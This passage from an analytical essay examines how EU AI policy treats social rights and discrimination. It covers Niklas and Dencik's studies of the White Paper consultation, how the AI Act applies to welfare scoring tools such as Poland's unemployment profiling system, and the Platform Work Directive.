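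They could also give the engineer a different target. Besides counting wrong records, the health fund could count how many sick people leave without treatment after e-WUŚ shows them as uninsured, and compare the results for Roma, migrants and homeless people with those for everyone else. She could then test whether a change to the system reduced that number. But the fund would need data on ethnicity, which would reopen the dispute between equality and privacy groups.

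Their answer is less convincing on priorities. They write that unfair machine learning and data mining are not the primary means by which discrimination "is or will be" practised. Thirty interviews cannot measure that, and "will be" makes the claim a forecast about systems that most of the interviewees barely knew. The right priority probably differs from case to case. Correcting one record might have helped the Romani girl the same day, but the Swedish police register would have been unacceptable however many of its records were corrected.

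### Dencik's case for collective action

Dencik develops the argument by asking who should act. She thinks most European responses either treat injustice as a matter of individual rights, such as control over one's own data, or rely on the market, through company ethics codes and technical products that reduce bias. In both cases the powerful can carry on much as before. She takes the idea of "rescuing" justice from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who believed that justice concerns how people treat one another in all parts of life, not only the rules of public institutions. She also adopts Gangadharan and Niklas's point that both the problem and its solution "may not actually be about data". In practice, she writes, this would require a radical change in who takes part in decisions.

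Dencik's examples are mostly collective. She cites research showing that workplaces with works councils or co-determination laws, which give employees a say in how a company is run, deal better with data systems. Many trade unions are now trying to organise workers more widely instead of focusing on data rights. Dencik also cites the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that data about one person can affect many others. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to weigh those interests together, because individual control over data cannot.

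Dencik wants engineers to compare what a system optimises with the task it is supposed to perform. A welfare program might meet every target for finding fraud and still fail to get money to people who need it. She also points to designs that work against an institution's system to protect the people it harms.

Parts of her argument need stronger evidence. She cites the 2019 article to support her claim that digital and human rights organisations dominate policy debates, often at the expense of community groups. She may be right, but the interviews recorded what organisations cared about, not whom officials listened to. She herself also describes how Dutch campaigners used human rights law to win a court case against SyRI, a data system used in welfare.

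Her workplace examples are also hard to transfer to welfare. Employees can bargain with an employer who needs their labour, but a homeless man listed as uninsured in e-WUŚ has no such leverage over the health fund. He would need an organisation to press his case, as disabled people had when campaigners rewrote the funding formula.

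## What place do social rights have in the EU's AI policy?

The scoring tool, the insurance checks and the disability formula were all matters of Polish law. In 2020 Niklas and Dencik looked for social rights in the European Union's plans for common AI rules and found very little. The law the EU has since adopted covers more of welfare and work than their findings would suggest, but it mostly regulates how offices and employers use AI rather than what people receive.

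### A policy built around the single market

In the working paper *European Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2020), Niklas and Dencik map the institutions that shape EU policy on AI, including the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, the Parliament, expert groups, funding programmes, advisory committees and agencies. EU documents had mentioned AI since the 1970s, but interest grew sharply after 2017, and more than 240 documents mentioned it in 2018.

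Niklas and Dencik find that EU technology policy had long served the single market. Even the early case for data protection law had more to do with creating common markets than with human rights. Concerns about jobs and welfare were just as old, but one of the strongest social arguments came from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, trade unions and other groups and has only an advisory role. The EESC said that retraining workers was not enough and wanted a debate on taxation, the funding of social protection and how to share the gains from digitalisation.

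The Commission set out its plans in the White Paper on AI of February 2020. One half, the "ecosystem of excellence", aimed to raise investment in AI to €20 billion a year. The other half, the "ecosystem of trust", proposed a risk-based approach, in which duties depend on how dangerous a use of AI is. New rules would apply only to high-risk applications, which normally had to be in a sensitive sector, such as healthcare, and be used in a way likely to cause significant harm. Makers of these applications would have to use good data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The White Paper mentioned once that AI can support social rights, and otherwise touched on healthcare, employment and benefits only in passing.

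### One mention of social rights

The Commission invited comments on the White Paper until June 2020 and received 1,215 contributions. For *What rights matter?*, Niklas and Dencik searched the answers to the online questionnaire for keywords, then read submissions from 74 selected organisations and four opinions from European bodies such as the data protection supervisor. They coded passages by topic and compared companies, trade unions, campaigners and public authorities.

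| Keyword in the questionnaire answers | Mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Fundamental rights | 249 |
| Privacy | 226 |
| Human rights | 217 |
| Discrimination | 196 |
| Healthcare | 129 |
| Education | 108 |
| Workers | 49 |
| Collective bargaining | 4 |
| Labour rights or workers' rights | 2 |
| Social rights, or similar terms | 1 |
| Social security or social protection | 1 |

People wrote about health care and education quite often but hardly ever described them as social rights. Niklas and Dencik suspect that many of these mentions were about medical innovation and digital skills. People barely mentioned social security, which lacked the appeal of those topics.

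Fifteen of the longer submissions referred explicitly to social rights. They came from trade unions, disability groups, health insurers and social security bodies, among others. Several treated social rights only as a matter of discrimination, such as when biased software affects who gets a job. Others used social rights to argue for AI, much as India's Supreme Court had used the right to social security to defend Aadhaar. The Irish government, for example, expected AI-based diagnosis to improve living standards.

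Only six submissions connected AI in public services with rights. REIF, which represents French social security institutions, wanted the EU to treat all of social security as high-risk. Access Now, a digital rights group, went further and called for a ban on using AI alone to decide who gets essential public services. The Swedish union confederation LO came closest to Niklas's own question when it asked what happens to the values built into welfare systems when offices automate those systems.

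Trade unions wrote the most about work. All ten in the sample warned that AI lets employers monitor staff constantly. Their proposals ranged from control over personal data to collective bargaining over algorithms. IndustriAll, a federation of industrial unions, wanted a European fund for workers and regions that lose out from AI. Such a fund would redistribute money, but control over data is a procedural safeguard, so even the unions did not rely only on social rights in Niklas and Dencik's sense.

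### How much the consultation can show

The Commission's questionnaire probably influenced these results. It had 16 closed and 10 open questions, and its ready-made answers included "AI may breach fundamental rights". One question dealt with workers' rights, but none mentioned social rights as such. People tend to repeat the words in a question, so the keyword counts partly reflect the Commission's vocabulary and are better evidence of what it put on the agenda than of what respondents cared about. The keywords are also in English, so the search may have missed a few mentions in responses written in other languages, such as LO's in Swedish.

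Niklas and Dencik chose organisations partly for their relevance to social rights, and included 10 of the 22 trade unions but only 15 of the 222 companies. The share of submissions that mentioned social rights explicitly, 15 out of 74, is therefore almost certainly higher than in the consultation as a whole. This strengthens their argument, because even in a sample that favours social rights, about four in five organisations did not mention them explicitly.

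Niklas and Dencik offer several explanations. European integration has always put the market first, and social rights are politically controversial. Technology policy concentrates on managing risk and funding innovation, and this focus attracts organisations that know more about data than about welfare. These explanations are plausible, and the interviews with campaigners support the last one. But Niklas and Dencik studied documents, not the officials who wrote them, so they cannot tell which explanation matters most.

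A simpler explanation is that the EU deals with social questions in policy documents other than those on AI. Niklas and Dencik themselves point out that its 2021 action plan on social rights covers workplace surveillance and algorithmic management, so someone who reads only the AI documents will miss some of what the EU does about AI.

### Discrimination as a manageable risk

Unlike social rights, discrimination became a central concern of EU policy. In their 2024 article on the "twin objective" of market and risk, Niklas and Dencik examine policy documents and consultations from 2017 to 2023 to see what officials meant by it. They find that EU policy treats discrimination as an unavoidable risk of AI that depends on the situation and technical features. In this view, developers and users can assess the risk and manage it through procedures, and a market in trustworthy AI supports these procedures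 because buyers have a reason to prefer compliant products.

Niklas and Dencik value this as a response to some of the criticism of AI, but warn that it may also "contain and neutralize such critique". For example, a welfare office's software might flag migrants for fraud checks too often. If officials define the problem as a biased model, the supplier can adjust the model and sell it again, and nobody has to ask why the office puts so much more effort into finding fraud than into finding people who are missing out on benefits.

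The legal basis of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, fits the first half of their argument. The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of its treaty, which allows common rules for the single market. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competing European values under the spotlight of the AI Act* (2024) likewise describes market freedoms and fundamental rights as two sets of values that the Act has to reconcile. It is harder to establish whether this neutralises criticism, because that would require evidence that critics gave up or lost support. The documents behind their argument also end in 2023, before the EU adopted the final Act.

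A later amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), gives their interpretation some support. It allows more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It mentions tools that assess applications for public permits and may shut some groups out of public services. The amendment treats discrimination as an error to find and fix, as Niklas and Dencik would expect. It could also help the equality groups that had complained they could not prove discrimination without such data.

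### What the AI Act covers

The Act bans a few practices and classes others as high-risk. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or reclaim them. It also covers systems used for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring, and the allocation of tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. Several demands from 2020 therefore made it into the law.

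| What organisations wanted in 2020 | The AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| EESC: treat systems for dismissing and assessing workers as high-risk | High-risk |
| EESC: no emotion detection at work | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| REIF: treat all of social security as high-risk | High-risk if the system evaluates eligibility; some administrative tools are exempt |
| Access Now: no decisions by AI alone on essential public services | Allowed, but high-risk |
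| industriAll: a fund for workers and regions that lose out from AI | Not included |

The EU largely accepted the proposals about which systems to regulate. It left out the proposed fund, but that would have needed a separate budget law anyway.

Both the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it, have duties. The provider must manage risks, check the data, document the system and make human oversight possible. Before using such a system, a public authority must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment that describes how it will use the system, whom this may affect, what harm could follow and what it will do if the harm occurs.

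The impact assessment is the best place to raise social rights, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes them. If an AI system calculated Ewa's need score, her office would have to consider that people who score below 40 could lose €250 a month, and it could record this as a threat to their social security. But the Act would not oblige the office to pay her more, since national law sets the cut-off and the amount.

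The ban on social scoring can stop a system altogether. It applies when an AI system evaluates people over a period of time, based on their behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to worse treatment. That treatment must also be unjustified, out of proportion to their behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* state that the ban protects "relevant social and economic rights", among others. One of their examples of a banned practice is a welfare agency predicting fraud from irrelevant facts such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. The agency could still use relevant, lawfully collected data.

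The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but most high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and employment. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems put on the market before the rules apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A claimant whose benefits office already uses a scoring system may therefore have to wait more than three years for the new protections.

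### Would the Polish scoring tool count?

The Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices describe a labour agency that uses AI to score unemployed people on relevant facts, such as age and education, but also on marital status, chronic illness or addiction. In a footnote, the Commission adds that Poland had a similar system and cites Panoptykon's 2015 report. This comparison does not establish that the AI Act would have banned the Polish tool.

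The Act probably would not have applied to the Polish program. It covers only "AI systems", which must infer from the data they receive how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined solely by people, and the Polish program only applied a fixed points formula that people had written. The ministry's statistician had adjusted the formula on pilot data, so a lawyer might argue that people did not define every rule by hand. But the ministry had set the target for that adjustment, and the program itself inferred nothing.

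If the ministry replaced the formula with a machine-learning model trained on past records, the model would be an AI system, and almost certainly a high-risk one. The Commission's high-risk examples in *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include tools that an employment agency uses to assign people to vocational training. Its *Essential Services* page also lists systems that assess and prioritise applications for unemployment support. The Act exempts some tools that perform only minor or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Leaving the final choice to clerks would not exempt the model, because the Commission's examples include systems that only make recommendations to a case handler.

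A ban would be less certain even then. The ministry could argue that education, disability and time out of work are relevant to finding a job, and that a proper statute allowed it to use them. Its case would be weaker if people with serious difficulties lost access to training because of their scores, which a court might consider unjustified.

Oddly, a crude points table would probably fall outside the Act, while a carefully tested model that did the same job would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. For an unemployed person in profile III, it makes no difference whether a computer learned the cut-off or an official set it. This is a good reason to share Gangadharan and Niklas's doubts about starting from the technology.

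The GDPR would fill part of the gap, because its rules on automated decisions do not depend on the definition of AI. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, even if another organisation decides on the loan. Polish clerks rarely overrode the computer's result, so a claimant could argue strongly that the score was itself an automated decision. That would give the claimant procedural safeguards, such as human review, but would not entitle them to a place on a training course.

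### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as food delivery or taxi apps, goes further towards social rights. The Commission was already planning an initiative on their working conditions when Niklas and Dencik mapped its policies in 2020. Niklas later welcomed the draft directive in an LSE essay on "Social Europe", the idea that the EU should protect social standards as well as the market. The EU adopted the final version in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

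Under the Platform Work Directive's most important rule, a person is presumed to be an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A courier who gains employee status may become entitled to the minimum wage, paid leave and social insurance. The directive also includes procedural safeguards. For example, a human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and platforms must involve workers' representatives when they evaluate their automated systems.

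The directive also avoids the problem with the Polish formula, because it covers automated systems that take or support decisions with significant effects on workers, whether or not they use AI. A simple points table that determined which couriers got the best shifts would be covered. Niklas's approval of the draft was therefore reasonable, although the benefits depend on how each country defines direction and control and how well it enforces the rules. People who claim welfare have no equivalent EU law.

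### The case for regulating by risk

Supporters of the risk-based approach can point out that most AI systems have little effect on anyone's rights, and that strict rules for all of them would needlessly burden small companies. Yadav's *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024* describes the Act as pioneering and a possible model for other countries, but criticises its rigid categories. The risk-based approach also allows regulators to act before a system harms anyone, whereas Panoptykon won its court case after Polish job centres had already started scoring people.

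Organisations that care about social rights have also used this approach. REIF asked for high-risk status because it wanted more protection for people who depend on social security. Niklas and Dencik are right that risk management can narrow a political dispute to technical questions, but in this case it also let a social security body make a practical demand that the EU could largely accept.

Supporters also point to the limits of the EU's powers. National governments decide how generous their benefits are, and member states would hardly have let a law on AI set Ewa's supplement, so criticising the AI Act for not redistributing income is a little unfair. Criticism of the EU's priorities is fairer, since the White Paper planned to direct billions of euros into AI and could have included more on who should benefit.

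Enforcement is a more practical weakness. Ljungholm (2026), in *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated…*, argues that the Act places its heaviest duties on providers instead of the companies whose use of AI most directly affects people, and that those most at risk will struggle to use their legal protections. This allocation of duties matters less when the state builds its own software. The Polish labour ministry developed the scoring tool, so it would have had a provider's duties, but only if the tool's formula had counted as AI.
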